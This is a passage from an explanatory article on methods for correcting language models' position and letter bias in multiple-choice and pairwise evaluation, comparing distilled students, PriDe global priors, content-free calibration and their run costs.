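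Training student models to copy the averages worked for comparing summaries but mostly failed on harder questions. When judging fluency, the best student picked the better summary 64.9% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the averaged FlanT5-11B it had learned from. On the RACE++ reading questions, most students scored about 27%, little better than guessing.

Liusie and colleagues therefore gave a second kind of student one answer from the large model as a hint, which the student could correct. The best of these students scored 68.1% on RACE++ with one call to the large model, Llama-7B. Llama-7B alone needed all 24 orderings to reach 68.3%. The student was still sensitive to order, but less so than Llama-7B (0.25 compared with 0.67).

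Black-box access requires estimating the averages from random draws. On RACE++, using more than 32 draws per training question brought no further improvement. The student needed about 30,000 training questions to match full averaging on RACE++, and its performance at judging the coherence of summaries levelled off at about 2,000 examples.

Training a student reduces the total number of runs only if the student is then used on enough new questions. Running 24 orderings of 30,000 questions takes 720,000 runs, and the student then saves 23 runs on each new question. It has to answer about 31,000 questions to make up for the initial runs, before counting the computation needed to train and run it. For pairs of summaries, 2,000 examples take only 4,000 runs, but the student saves just one run per pair, so it has to judge 4,000 pairs. Liusie and colleagues tested students only on the kind of task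 they were trained on, and a new task may require another round of training.

### One correction for every question

The main argument against averaging on every prompt is that a model's bias may be similar enough across prompts for one estimate to serve them all. This is the idea behind the fixed correction by Zheng and colleagues, which they call PriDe. In formulas, it has three steps:

1. Run each question i in a small sample in all K rotations σ, and average the logarithms: rᵢ(k) ∝ exp[(1/K) × Σ log p(k | σ)], rescaled to add up to 1.
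2. Average these results over the sample to get the global prior, r(k).
3. Run every other question once and divide by the global prior: p′(k) ∝ p(k) / r(k).

*SATA-BENCH* (2025) gives an example in which the prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter. A model then gives a new question the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so its uncorrected answer is A. Dividing by the prior gives 1.25, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the answer becomes B. (The paper prints the third number as 1.0 by mistake.)

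The method adds few runs. With 1,000 four-option questions and a 5% sample, 50 questions need four runs each and 950 need one, for a total of 1,150. That is 15% more than running each question once, compared with 300% more for all rotations and 2,300% more for all orderings.

The assumption that questions share a bias enters only at step 2. As evidence for it, Zheng and colleagues report that priors transferred reasonably well between the four subject areas of MMLU and ARC-Challenge, although accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. They recommend estimating the priors again when the questions change.

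Their other evidence that the bias is similar across questions is that the global prior was about the same whether they estimated it from 2% of the questions or 20%. This doesn't show similarity, because an average over many questions is stable even if the questions differ widely. Two percent of MMLU is about 280 questions. If the prior for A had a standard deviation of 0.15 between questions, its average over 280 of them would have a standard error of only about 0.009. The spread of the per-question priors from step 1 would be a much better test, and anyone who uses PriDe has already computed those priors.

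In the 2024 experiments, one correction recovered little of the possible gain for the Llama models on exam questions but most of it for FlanT5-11B on coherence judgments. Newer tests of PriDe also had mixed results. In the study by Ok and colleagues, it narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst letters, but 15.4% of pairs of models still swapped ranks between rotations, the same share as without it. PriDe stabilised some answers but destabilised nearly as many. Multiplying the probabilities from an ordering and its reverse reduced the share of swapped pairs to 10.6%. Ok and colleagues also note that, in the 2025 tests by Guda and colleagues, PriDe improved results on the measure of bias that Zheng and colleagues had used but worsened them on other measures on average.

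In *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, the results for PriDe still varied noticeably with the choice of orderings, even with as many random orderings as options. One reason may be that random orderings, unlike rotations, don't always put each answer in each position equally often.

Methods like PriDe apply the same correction to every ordering of the options. This makes answers consistent if the correction is exact and the bias only multiplies the probabilities, so Guda and colleagues are not quite right to object that it can't. These methods fail when the global prior is wrong for the question, or when the bias changes with the arrangement of the options.

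PriDe is efficient for reducing a model's typical preference for certain letters across a benchmark, but it protects any single answer much less. When Ok and colleagues applied PriDe and then multiplied the probabilities from an ordering and its reverse, the accuracy gap fell to 5.3 points, lower than with either method alone. This combination takes about 2,100 runs for 1,000 four-option questions.

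### Estimating the bias from an empty question

An even cheaper method uses no real questions. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, keep the instructions and worked examples but replace the input with text that has no content, such as "N/A". Any preference the model then shows can't come from the input. Dividing by these probabilities removes the preference from real questions:

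p′(k) ∝ p(k) / p(k | empty input).

For listed options, a user could replace the question and every option with "N/A". This takes one run per prompt template, regardless of the number of questions. The user can repeat it whenever the instructions, language or examples change, which is useful because examples can change which letter a model favours. Zheng and colleagues found that llama-30B avoided C when the prompt had no examples but favoured it when there were five.

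The method can't detect a bias that depends on the question. It gives the same correction for two good options and two poor ones, although some models favour the first position in one case and the second in the other. The empty prompt is also unlike anything the model will have to answer in practice, so the model's preference on it may not match its usual one.

Ok and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which content-free estimates sometimes made results worse. They did not test such estimates, and nobody seems to have compared them with full averaging on recent models. Ok and colleagues instead tested a related correction that divides by each letter's average probability over a sample of real questions. It reduced the accuracy gap to 8.2 points, slightly better than PriDe's 9.6, but also left the share of rank swaps at 15.4%.

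### Choosing a method from a sample

A user can find out which correction a task needs by running a sample of its questions in every ordering. For 100 four-option questions, this takes 2,400 runs. Once the probabilities are stored, the user can try every correction without running the model again. To keep the comparison fair, the user should estimate the single set of weights on one half of the questions and test it on the other.

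| Result in the sample | Likely cause | Reasonable choice for the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Few answers change with the order | Order has little effect | One run in a random ordering |
| One set of weights stops most changes | A preference shared by the prompts | A single correction, such as PriDe |
| Only separate weights for each prompt stop most changes | A preference that differs between prompts | Averaging over rotations |
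| Neither stops most changes | Neighbouring options or random answers | Repeated runs to measure randomness, then averaging over many orderings |

Per-prompt prior matching is useful here because only it can distinguish the third row from the fourth. If a set of 10,000 four-option questions turns out to need only one correction, the sample and the single runs total 12,300 runs, compared with 240,000 for full averaging.

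The sample should resemble the real task in its subjects, language, examples and difficulty, since each can change the bias. With 50 questions in each half, a difference of a few unstable answers could be due to chance, so it should not decide between two methods.

Comparisons between two texts rarely need this procedure. A pair has only two orderings, so a user who can run every comparison twice can average the two verdicts without assuming anything about how the bias works.
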